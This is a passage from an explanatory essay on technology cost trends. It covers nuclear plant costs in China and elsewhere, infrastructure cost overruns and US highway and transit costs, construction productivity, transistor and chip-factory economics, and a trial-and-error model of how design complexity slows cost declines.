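They also complained that the data were not public, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics confused rising costs from one plant to the next with overruns against a single plant's budget, and the cost of components with the cost of complete installations. The second objection is a fair warning about comparing solar modules with finished nuclear plants. But complete solar farms also became much cheaper, so the contrast with nuclear power remains.

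The critics have the stronger case about the period since 1970, when costs usually rose. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) also finds that costs in seven countries turned from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s. But one real exception would show that the rise is not inevitable, so it matters a lot whether the South Korean figures are right.

### What kept Chinese costs down?

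China may be a second exception. Liu and colleagues, who compiled costs for individual Chinese plants, attribute this mostly to domestic supply chains. China imported complete reactors in the 1990s while its companies learned to make the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010 those companies began making more complex components, and China started building about 30 reactors using two domestic models. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones.

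This saving has little to do with learning by doing. In a seminar on *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu reported a close relation between a plant's cost and the share of its contracts that went to Chinese firms. Costs did not fall significantly with experience in one of the two main models. They did in the other, but Liu could not separate the effect of experience from the effects of cheaper suppliers and of building more units per site. Construction firms put up the buildings faster as they gained experience, while firms that installed equipment got slower.

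A switch to cheaper suppliers can happen only once, which would explain why costs halved and then stayed level. The switch would also explain why Chinese firms cannot easily match those low costs abroad. Liu says the same reactor costs about $2 per watt in China and twice as much in Pakistan.

France also replaced foreign technology with its own, yet its costs rose. A likely reason is that the French utility EDF changed the reactor design, while China at first kept to designs derived from French ones and changed who made the parts. When China introduced new reactor types after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the first units were slow and expensive to build. China's Taishan plant, which uses a French design, cost about 70% more than planned.

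Steady orders probably helped keep Chinese costs from rising again. The government has approved around ten reactors a year since 2022, and builders usually need five to six years for each one, while French and American projects take about twice as long. Caixin's *China’s Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026) puts spending on nuclear construction in 2025 at 161 billion yuan ($23.6 billion). ANI's *China’s nuclear generation capacity increased by 87% in a decade* (2026) reports that China has 36 reactors under construction, more than 49% of the world total.

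The Chinese cost data are weak. Liu took them from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and environmental impact assessments, and no independent auditor has checked them. He tried to use final costs, but the assessments give the planned investment, which can be lower than the final cost. The figures for domestic content come from the companies themselves, which publicise them as an achievement.

Liu also had to remove interest from the totals, assuming a rate of 3.5%. That assumption matters less, because for a six-year project with even spending, a true rate of 5% would change the overnight cost by only about 5%, far too little to explain a halving. Comparisons of cost levels between countries are less reliable than the Chinese trend, because they also depend on exchange rates and inflation.

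### Weighing the explanations

Safety rules raised American costs. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators tightened their requirements. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that the accident lengthened American construction times by about 31%. In their model, a delay of that size raises costs by between a third and two thirds, depending on the version.

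American costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations also came before it. Costs also varied widely among plants under the same national regulator. Of those finished in 1986, Catawba 2 cost €2,000 per kilowatt and Hope Creek €6,250. Changes to the rules may matter more than how strict the rules are, because builders have to tear out finished work to meet a new standard. French costs rose despite stable rules, though much less than American ones. These comparisons can't show what American plants would have cost under the rules of 1970, or how many accidents the later rules prevented.

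**Larger and more complex units.** Studies disagree on whether larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that they did in France. However, the larger French reactors were also built later and took longer to build, so an ordinary regression gave no significant results. They then combined these overlapping variables, a method that cannot show which one raised costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel could compare American reactors of many sizes, and estimated that a reactor 10% larger costs about 5% less per kilowatt, after allowing for its longer construction. Size alone therefore seems a poor explanation for rising costs. The new designs introduced with larger reactors are a better one, at least in France.

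Changes during construction fit the American accounts of rising costs well, since redesign and rework need more engineers and supervisors and leave crews waiting. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* (2020) also mentions late changes to suit conditions at individual sites. New rules caused some of these changes, so their cost overlaps with that of regulation, and nobody has measured the two separately.

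Builders' lack of practice cannot explain why American costs rose fastest while utilities had dozens of reactors under construction, but it is a more convincing explanation for recent projects. After Three Mile Island, no new American plant was started until 2009, and crews at Vogtle then worked very slowly. France completed its last N4 reactor in 2002 and began building Flamanville 3 in 2007. According to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025), that reactor was supposed to cost €3.2 billion and take 54 months, but took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion. Both projects also used new designs, so it is unclear how much lost skills contributed to these problems.

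Toke's *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West* attributes the high costs to the Baumol effect: as other industries become more productive, wages rise in every industry, so work that still takes as many hours becomes more expensive. He expects Chinese costs to rise for this reason. Wages surely contributed, but American nuclear sites also needed many more hours for the same work, which the Baumol effect does not explain. South Korea's wages also rose a great deal while its reported nuclear costs fell.

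The best-supported explanation for rising nuclear costs is unstable projects, in which designs, rules or builders kept changing. Stable programmes in France, South Korea and China did better. But apart from South Korea's unaudited figures, there is little evidence that stability produces a long decline in costs like that of solar modules.

### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors are an attempt to make nuclear plants more the way solar panels are made. They typically produce up to about 300 megawatts, and most of each reactor would be built in a factory and shipped to the site. Published forecasts of nuclear learning rates range from 1% to 10%, with the forecasts for small reactors near the top of that range.

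The Vogtle and VC Summer projects partly tested factory construction. Suppliers prefabricated large steel sections of the reactor buildings, but the steelwork was no faster overall. Crews still had to weld the modules together and install pipes and cables, and the modules needed extra quality checks. A reactor that leaves the factory nearly complete might avoid some of this work.

Small reactors also lose the savings from size. If Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate held for them, a 300-megawatt reactor would cost about 89% more per kilowatt than a 1,000-megawatt one. At a learning rate of 10%, making up the difference would take six doublings, or about 64 units. These figures are rough because the smallest reactor in their data produced 478 megawatts and a simpler design could cost less from the start.

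American plans for new reactors in general assume faster learning. According to a Department of Energy report quoted by the policy writer Roger Pielke, a well-run first plant would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt, and that may need to fall to about $3,600. Reaching the lower figure within 10 to 20 reactors, which the department thinks is possible, would require a learning rate of 12% to 15%.

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether small reactors get cheaper as more are built. China's first, Linglong-1, was due to start operating in the first half of 2026, according to New Kerala's *China's Nuclear Capacity Soars 87% in a Decade with Standardized Building Strategy* (2026). A single reactor cannot show a trend in cost, and Toke doubts that companies will ever order enough small reactors for mass production.

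## Why do large infrastructure projects seldom get cheaper with practice?

Nuclear plants are an extreme case of a wider problem. Dams, railways and roads also tend to go over budget, and some kinds of project have become far more expensive to build than they were in the 1960s. A cost overrun is the amount by which one project exceeds its budget, whereas cost escalation is a rise, over years or decades, in the real cost of building the same kind of thing. If planners expect a new tunnel to cost three times as much as the last one, and it does, the cost has escalated without an overrun. Learning curves describe escalation or its opposite, but researchers have much better data on overruns.

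### How far projects exceed their budgets

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project planning, has built the largest database of project overruns. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) report in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* that it covers more than 16,000 projects, and they compare 11,011 of these, from 126 countries. They divide each project's actual cost by the estimate decision makers had when they approved the project, with both figures adjusted for inflation.

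| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

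Some of the samples are small, and the 2% for solar power is a single project. But a separate study of ten types of energy project also ranked nuclear power highest and solar lowest, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

The mean cost overrun can be misleading, especially for IT. Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild* that IT projects that run more than 50% over budget have an average overrun of 453%. That minority accounts for all of the 73% mean, so the other four fifths must have finished slightly under budget on average.

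### Why budgets are too low

Flyvbjerg mainly blames the people who make the estimates. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, a 2013 paper he co-wrote, gives two explanations. One is the planning fallacy, in which managers judge a project by its own plan and ignore how similar projects turned out. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate the cost to win approval. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, treats changes of scope as a symptom of planners underestimating how much work a project involves, with the missing work added later as a "change".

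Longer projects also carry more risk. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that each additional year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk of public IT projects.

Flyvbjerg's other main explanation is bespoke design. A dam has to fit its valley, whereas a solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times. In the 2026 study, the four project types that the researchers class as fully modular (solar, wind, transmission lines and pipelines) had a mean overrun of 12%, against 54% for everything else. This comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody has a good measure of modularity. The researchers took the four types with the smallest overruns and argued that these were the modular ones, which almost guaranteed a gap between the groups. IT projects also make up just over half of the second group, and without them its mean overrun would be about 33%.

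The researchers add that extreme overruns in the second group are so common that the fitted distribution has no finite mean. But *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, a related paper, finds this only for IT, one of the 23 project types, so the result probably has little bearing on dams or railways.

### Disputes over the overrun data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 analysis of 258 transport projects that began this research. They argued that its sample was unrepresentative, accused Flyvbjerg of cherry-picking, and wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the time of contracting, which is usually later and higher than the one the study used.

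In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that the right starting point for measuring overruns depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging contractors, but Flyvbjerg's team wanted to know whether politicians had accurate figures when they decided to build. They agreed that their sample was unrepresentative, but said it probably understated overruns because organisations that keep good records tend to manage projects better. They added that Love's own earlier study had found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian projects, compared with 86% in theirs.

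The reply is convincing that overruns are common, but less convincing about their cause. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can appear even when nobody is deluded or lying. Suppose many possible roads would each cost $100 million, and honest estimates range evenly from $80 million to $120 million. If a government approves only the roads with estimates below $90 million, their average estimate will be $85 million, and they will overrun by about 18%. The effect grows with the uncertainty of the estimates, so it could explain part of the gap in overruns between dams and solar farms.

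The size of an overrun also depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022, which avoids the problem of choosing a sample. Estimates rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but final costs were only about 7% above the estimate at the go-ahead. A minority of projects with very large increases caused most of the rise. In the Netherlands, most projects came in under budget during construction, according to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

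Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, thinks the underlying problem is that governments commit to projects too early. Sweden hardly ever drops a project from its plan, however much its estimated cost rises. Landowners and municipalities know this, so they can demand expensive extras in return for their cooperation.

Flyvbjerg proposes raising each estimate based on the record of similar projects. This would make budgets more accurate and might stop some bad projects, but the projects that went ahead would cost as much as before.

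### Why American highways tripled in cost

The best evidence of rising costs comes from the Interstate Highway System, which American states built to common federal standards, mostly with federal money. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, digitised each state's yearly spending on new construction and matched it with the miles that state opened. In 2016 dollars, a mile cost about $8.5 million from 1958 to 1963 and about three times as much in the 1980s, with the rise beginning around 1970.

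Practice could have offset little of this. States had opened more than half of the mileage by 1970, so the total less than doubled afterwards. Even if costs had fallen by 20% with each doubling, as Wright found for aeroplanes, practice would have lowered them by less than 20%.

Brooks and Liscow found that slope, water, population density and fixed differences between states together explained none of the increase, which counts against the idea that states left the hardest stretches until last. Real construction wages and materials prices barely rose. Land and preliminary engineering together made up no more than 28% of spending in any year with data, and their share fell. States must therefore have been using more labour and materials per mile.

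The additional work included more elevated road, whose share was 28% higher after 1970 than before, more curved routes, and noise walls, which had hardly existed earlier. Brooks and Liscow attribute part of this to "citizen voice", the greater power of residents to influence construction through new environmental laws, lawsuits and local campaigns. One section of Interstate 696 near Detroit, planned through a largely Jewish neighbourhood, cost three times as much as an earlier section. After decades of opposition, Michigan agreed to build the road below ground level, cover parts of it with three 700-foot plazas, and hire a rabbi as a consultant.

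In the study's statistical breakdown, rising incomes and house prices account for 53% of the increase in costs, and adding the growth in land-use lawsuits raises this to 65%. These figures are uncertain because the breakdown relies on the relation between income and cost before 1970, and a different test in the same study shows no significant relation in that period. That test does show one after 1970, which fits the idea that richer residents gained new ways to get what they wanted around then, though many other things also changed in America at that time.

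A mile of highway built in 1985 was therefore a different product from one built in 1960, much as later coal plants were cleaner than earlier ones. Some of the extra spending made neighbourhoods quieter, and nobody has shown how much of it was wasted. Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found in *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?* that the price of new lane miles more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, while Interstate spending per mile driven fell by 10%.

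### Urban rail costs in different countries

Comparing countries shows how much of a project's high cost is avoidable. The Transit Costs Project's *Why do transit-infrastructure projects in New York cost 20 times more* describes a database covering more than 20,000 km of urban rail built in 54 countries since the late 1960s. New York pays about 20 times as much per kilometre as Seoul. The Eno Center for Transportation, which compiles similar figures, warns that agencies report costs inconsistently, but this could hardly produce a gap that large.

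Difficult ground is not the main reason either. The project's final report, quoted in Planetizen's *Why U.S. Transit Projects Cost So Much* (2023), says that low-cost countries have coped with earthquakes, awkward geology and archaeological remains. It gives Spain, Italy, Turkey and Sweden as examples of low costs. The United States pays more even though it builds most of its lines at ground level, which is much cheaper than tunnelling.

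The researchers compared Boston and New York in detail with cases in Italy, Sweden and Turkey. In a summary on Upcarta, they attribute high American costs to labour, procurement, soft costs and the stations. The American stations had more rooms for staff and equipment than those abroad, mezzanines along their full length, and custom designs where other countries used standard ones. Weak public agencies may raise costs further. An engineer quoted in the Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities* said that Los Angeles County's habit of leaving planning to private consultants works for car parks but not for railways.

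Case studies like these cannot measure how much each cause contributes, but they suggest that a city can build metro lines for decades without learning to build them cheaply if it designs each station from scratch.

### Construction productivity and Baumol's cost disease

Construction as a whole has a poor productivity record. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the US Construction Sector* (Figueroa, 2023), a post about a study of the same name, reports that value added per construction worker fell by about 40% between 1970 and 2020, while productivity in the American economy roughly doubled. Value added is measured in dollars, so a faulty price index could exaggerate the fall. But the study itself (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) also counted physical output in housing construction, and found that productivity there had stagnated or fallen too.

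In many industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity. Researchers found that in construction, the more productive states did not gain a larger share of the country's building work, and if anything their share fell. This may be one reason large projects seldom get cheaper. A likely explanation is that builders cannot ship a bridge, so a firm in an expensive region faces little competition from a better one elsewhere. Local rules and custom designs also make it harder to reuse a method that worked on the last site. If residents obtain noise walls and plazas, crews work more hours for each mile, which counts as lower productivity when output is measured in miles. Economists have not established how much each of these factors matters.

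Stagnant productivity also exposes construction to the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease, which Toke blames for high nuclear costs. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described it in 1965 for the performing arts. The labour cost of one unit of output is

w / q

where w is the hourly wage and q is output per hour. In most industries both rise together, so the ratio stays roughly level. If wages rise by 2% a year above inflation and builders' output per hour stays flat, labour costs per unit double in 35 years. If labour was 40% of the total at the start and other costs did not change, the whole project becomes 40% more expensive.

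Baumol's cost disease may explain a slow upward drift. Sweden's index of transport construction costs rose about 22% more than general prices between 2010 and 2022, or 1.7% a year, though wages may not have been the cause. Brooks and Liscow point out that the cost disease does not explain the tripling of Interstate costs, because construction wages hardly rose in real terms during those decades. It also does not explain why productivity stagnated.

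### Where repetition worked

Onshore wind farms are large construction projects that did get cheaper, by 70% over a decade according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Developers repeated the same basic unit, a turbine with a foundation, a tower, a set of blades, and a nacelle (the housing that holds the generator). Factories make most of these parts in series, and crews put up the same machine many times on one site. Turbines also grew larger, so repetition does not explain the whole 70%.

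Federal standards fixed the lane widths and design speeds of interstate highways, but each stretch still needed its own route, bridges and settlement with the people who lived beside it. This limited how much builders could repeat from one stretch to the next.

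## Why did transistors become cheap while chip factories became expensive?

Chip factories are also large construction projects, and the most advanced now cost tens of billions of dollars. Yet the transistors they make, the tiny switches that chips use to compute and store data, became cheaper for decades. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) gives yearly declines in memory-chip prices that compound to a more than 100,000-fold drop between 1974 and 1999.

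### The cost of one transistor

A factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into chips. The manufacturing cost of one working transistor is

W / (N · y)

The cost per working transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 5 trillion transistors, and the yield, the share of chips that work, is 80%. A billion working transistors then cost $2.50. If a new process raises the wafer cost by half and doubles the density of transistors, with the same yield, a billion working transistors cost $1.88, a quarter less.

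For decades, transistor density roughly doubled with each generation of manufacturing technology. The main step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Each generation made the smallest printable feature about 30% narrower, which roughly halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). New generations arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, and every two years once the makers of equipment, materials and chips began coordinating through an industry roadmap. Flamm calculates that if the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year on the three-year cycle and by almost 30% a year on the two-year cycle.

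The cost per area did stay nearly constant for a long time. Each generation needed more processing steps, but manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, most recently from 200 to 300 millimetres across in about 2002. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area and costs much less than 2.25 times as much to process. The industry expected to move to 450 millimetres around 2012, but never did. Figures that Intel published in 2015 therefore show wafer costs rising without a reset:

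| Year | Generation | Processing cost per area of wafer | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

(Generations take their names from a length in nanometres, or nm, though the recent names no longer match any dimension on the chip.)

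Processing became 2.5 times as expensive, but transistors still became 89% cheaper, or about 17% a year. Flamm suspects that Intel took the figures from a long-run trend rather than from measurements, because the area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% in each of the first five steps.

### How much chip makers learned from practice

Practice matters most for yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994) note in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and that this share can later fall below 10%. If the cost of a wafer stays constant, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%.

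Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the standard memory chips in computers. They had quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and its market share:

c = P · (1 - s/e)

P is the price, s the firm's share of the market, and e the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, which they set at 1.8. A firm with 18% of the market would then have a cost 10% below the price. (This cost is net of the future savings that come from the experience of making one more chip, which can justify selling below current cost, as with aircraft.)

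The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across types of chip. To measure how much firms learned from each other, Irwin and Klenow defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of all other firms' output. They estimated that fraction at about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a rival made. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many American commentators at the time believed they did.

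Rivals' output still mattered a lot because there was so much of it. A firm that had made 10% of the world's chips of one type would get nearly three quarters of its experience from the 90% its rivals had made.

Little of this experience carried over from one generation of chip to the next. Irwin and Klenow found marginally significant carryover in only two of the seven generations. The 20% therefore measures how quickly firms got better at making a particular chip. It cannot by itself explain the 100,000-fold fall, which needed a succession of new chips, each with smaller transistors.

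The 20% may also be too high. Irwin and Klenow could not control for research firms did after production began, and they cite an earlier study in which learning in DRAM was no longer significant once the regression included current output and time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once.

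### Rock's law

The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb named after Arthur Rock, an investor who helped finance Intel. For example, SemiAnalysis describes a recent plan for the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. The plan would cost $40 billion and provide capacity for 50,000 wafers a month.

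Lithography machines are the clearest case of rising equipment costs. The finest patterns now require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, and Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* puts the newest type at $300 million to $400 million.

Such a machine can still be cheap per wafer. If a $200 million machine exposed 100 wafers an hour for five years without stopping, each exposure would cost about $46. The actual cost per wafer is higher because machines do stop and a wafer needs many exposures, but an advanced wafer sells for $20,000 or more. The machines also save money elsewhere. TSMC says using extreme ultraviolet light in its 7 nm family reduced the number of patterning steps and improved yield.

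The same arithmetic applies to the whole factory. Its construction cost per transistor is its total construction cost divided by the number of wafers it processes in its lifetime and by the number of transistors per wafer. Suppose the cost of a new factory doubles every four years (Rock's law), the number of transistors per wafer doubles every two, and the number of wafers stays the same. After four years, a new factory costs twice as much but puts four times as many transistors on each wafer, so the construction cost per transistor has halved, a fall of 16% a year. Nuclear power lacks this offset, because a plant that costs twice as much does not produce four times as much electricity.

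The fall in construction cost per transistor depends on density continuing to grow quickly. If density rose by only 20% in four years while the cost of a factory doubled, the construction cost per transistor would rise by two thirds.

### Why so few manufacturers remain

A company also needs enough customers to keep a leading factory busy, or it will probably lose money on it. The $40 billion investment in Arizona comes to about $13,000 per wafer when spread over five years of full production. At half capacity it would be $27,000, more than the $20,000 selling price of a 3 nm wafer reported in TechPowerUp's *TSMC 3 nm Wafer Pricing to Reach $20,000*.

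There is room for few such factories. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Three or four sites on the scale of the Arizona plan would match that capacity.

In Irwin and Klenow's data, an average of 18 firms made each type of memory chip. By 2011, three companies, Samsung, Hynix and Micron, had 80% to 90% of DRAM sales. Almost all Japanese producers had left the market or were about to, and the last European one had filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Among companies that make chips to order, TSMC took about 73% of revenue in early 2026, Samsung 7% and China's SMIC 5%, according to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%*. Intel also makes advanced processors, but mostly ones it designed itself.

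Factory costs are probably not the only cause. If firms learn mainly from their own output, the largest producer gets the lowest costs, which helps it stay the largest. Chip design has also become more expensive. Flamm cites estimates that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014, so only products with very large sales can justify the newest process.

Staying in the lead requires constant investment. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, according to its *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. That was about a third of its revenue.

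### Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

The fall in the price of transistors slowed after about 2012. Several companies that design chips but do not make them complained that transistors cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, skipped that generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next. Memory prices fell by more than 25% a year between 2005 and 2011, but Korean export prices for DRAM rose slightly over the following five years.

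It is harder to say whether the cost of a transistor stopped falling altogether. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that it had been flat since the 28 nm generation. Or-Bach, who reports Shah's statement, had made the same claim in 2014, but he runs a company that develops an alternative way to build chips. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM objected in the mid-2010s that the charts of rising costs all came from one consultancy's model. Intel's own figures for the period show a steep fall, but Intel was trying to reassure its shareholders.

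Live in the Future, a website that compiles published estimates, calculates the cost per transistor by dividing wafer prices by transistor densities. The resulting cost fell by about 18% a year between 2004 and 2011 and by about 9% a year between 2011 and 2022. The second rate is probably too high, because the estimates use the best density each process can achieve, and real chips also contain memory and other circuits that have shrunk less. The estimates also ignore yield.

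How much the price per transistor changed with the 2 nm generation, which entered volume production in 2025, depends on the price of a 3 nm wafer. A 2 nm wafer sells for about $30,000, but TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives two conflicting prices for a 3 nm wafer, $20,000 and $25,000 to $27,000. TSMC says that a chip on N2P, the main version of the 2 nm process, has 1.15 times the density of one on its established 3 nm process. At equal yield, the price per transistor would therefore be either 30% higher than at 3 nm or within about 4% of it, and neither is close to the declines of earlier generations.

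The next process, A16, may be worse in this respect. TSMC promises at most 1.10 times the density of N2P, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 per wafer. That would raise the price per transistor by more than a third.

Customers still have a reason to buy these chips. Chips made with N2P use 36% less power than 3 nm chips at the same speed, which saves on electricity and cooling.

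These are prices, and TSMC's costs have risen much less. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$2,894 billion on 12.9 million wafers in 2024 and NT$3,809 billion on 15.0 million in 2025, so revenue per wafer rose by 13%. Its gross margin widened from 56.1% to 59.9%, which implies that cost per wafer rose by only about 3%. Most of the increase in revenue per wafer was extra profit, much as polysilicon producers profited when solar manufacturers ran short of silicon.

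Demand for AI chips has since made the shortage worse. Prices for some 3 nm wafers rose by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise prices for advanced processes by 5% to 10% in 2027, plus another 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they first ordered. *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (TechNews, 2026) attributes the basic rise to more expensive materials, equipment and overseas factories. The premium for extra capacity seems to result more from scarcity, and could disappear if supply catches up.

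### The research behind each doubling

Doubling the density of chips has also taken more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that keeping density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

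Research spending is a fixed cost, like a factory. Its 18-fold increase over four decades is only about 7% a year, and the number of transistors sold grew far faster, so the research cost per transistor fell. That could continue only while the market kept growing, which gives companies another reason to stop competing if their sales stagnate.

### Did official statistics miss part of the price decline?

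The American producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, but by only 3% a year between 2011 and 2015. Some economists suspect that part of this slowdown comes from how statisticians compile such indexes.

Such an index usually tracks the price of each model from month to month. Suppose a manufacturer sells a processor for $300, then launches one twice as fast for $300 without cutting the price of the old one. Neither model's price has changed, so the index stays level, even though $300 now buys twice the computing power.

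An alternative is to estimate statistically how much each feature of a chip adds to its price. One study that did this found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices had kept falling as fast as before. Flamm used the same method with detailed Intel price lists and more features, and found that the decline had slowed markedly. He thinks the first study got a different result because it left out features that affect the price.

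Another approach is to measure computing performance per dollar directly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, did this for processors and found that the cost of computation kept falling quickly until about 2015 and has fallen more slowly since. They also describe an index based on transistor counts, which shows a milder boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown afterward than the official figures do.

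The date of the slowdown depends partly on the task. Until about 2004, smaller transistors also ran faster, but then chips became too hot to speed up further, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Cores help only with work that software can divide between them. In Coyle and Hampton's data, speed on a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, while the total work a chip could do at once kept improving at its earlier pace for another decade. Their data come mostly from servers, which can use many cores. In Flamm's data on desktop processors, both measures were improving more slowly by 2005.

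The official index therefore probably missed some of the decline in microprocessor prices after the mid-2000s, but prices probably still fell more slowly than in the 1990s, when they dropped 50% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing the index in 2015, apparently over confidentiality, because so few manufacturers were left that it came close to disclosing Intel's prices.

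## Which features of a technology predict whether its cost will fall?

The histories of solar modules, reactors, roads and transistors suggest many reasons why costs fall or rise, but a forecaster needs to know which of them to look for in a technology that has no history yet. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) give one precise answer in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, using a small mathematical model of design complexity, or how strongly the parts of a technology depend on one another. They built the model to explain why so many learning curves follow a power law and why some are steeper than others.

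### A model of trial and error

In the model, a technology is a set of components, which can be physical parts or steps in a production process, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Components can be replaced. For example, a factory might move boxes across a room with a forklift at first and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it. In the simplest version, changing any component affects the costs of d components, including its own.

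One attempt at innovation has four steps:

1. Engineers pick a component at random.
2. They identify the d components whose costs depend on it.
3. They try a new version of all d components, and chance decides what each one now costs.
4. If the group's new total is below its old total, they keep the changes. Otherwise they go back to the old versions.

Suppose first that d = 1, so no component is linked to another, and that each new version of a component is equally likely to cost anything between $0 and $1. If the component now costs 10 cents, one attempt in ten will be cheaper, and those will cost 5 cents on average. At 5 cents, only one attempt in twenty succeeds. Each success roughly halves the cost but takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. Halving the cost again therefore means doubling the total number of attempts, so cost falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

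Links between components make an attempted improvement less likely to succeed. If d = 3, each attempt changes the costs of three components, and it succeeds only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones. When costs are low, the chance of this is proportional to the cube of the old total, so it falls to an eighth each time the total halves. Engineers then need eight times as many attempts, or three doublings, to halve the cost again.

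The model's other parameter, γ, measures how hard a single component is to improve. The chance that a new version costs less than some low amount c is proportional to c^γ. In the example above γ is 1. If it were 2, very cheap versions would be scarcer, and halving the cost of even an unlinked component would make the next success four times rarer. Putting the two together, the cost after t attempts is eventually proportional to

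t^(-1/(γd))

In other words, halving the cost takes γd doublings of the number of attempts. With γ = 1:

| Linked components (d) | How much rarer success becomes when cost halves | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |

If attempts rise in proportion to output, Wright's 20% for aeroplanes corresponds to a γd of about 3.

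The total number of components does not affect how fast cost falls in the long run. Having more of them only lengthens an early period in which cost barely falls. So a product can have thousands of parts and still improve quickly, provided that engineers can change most of them without having to change others.

### How one component can hold back the rest

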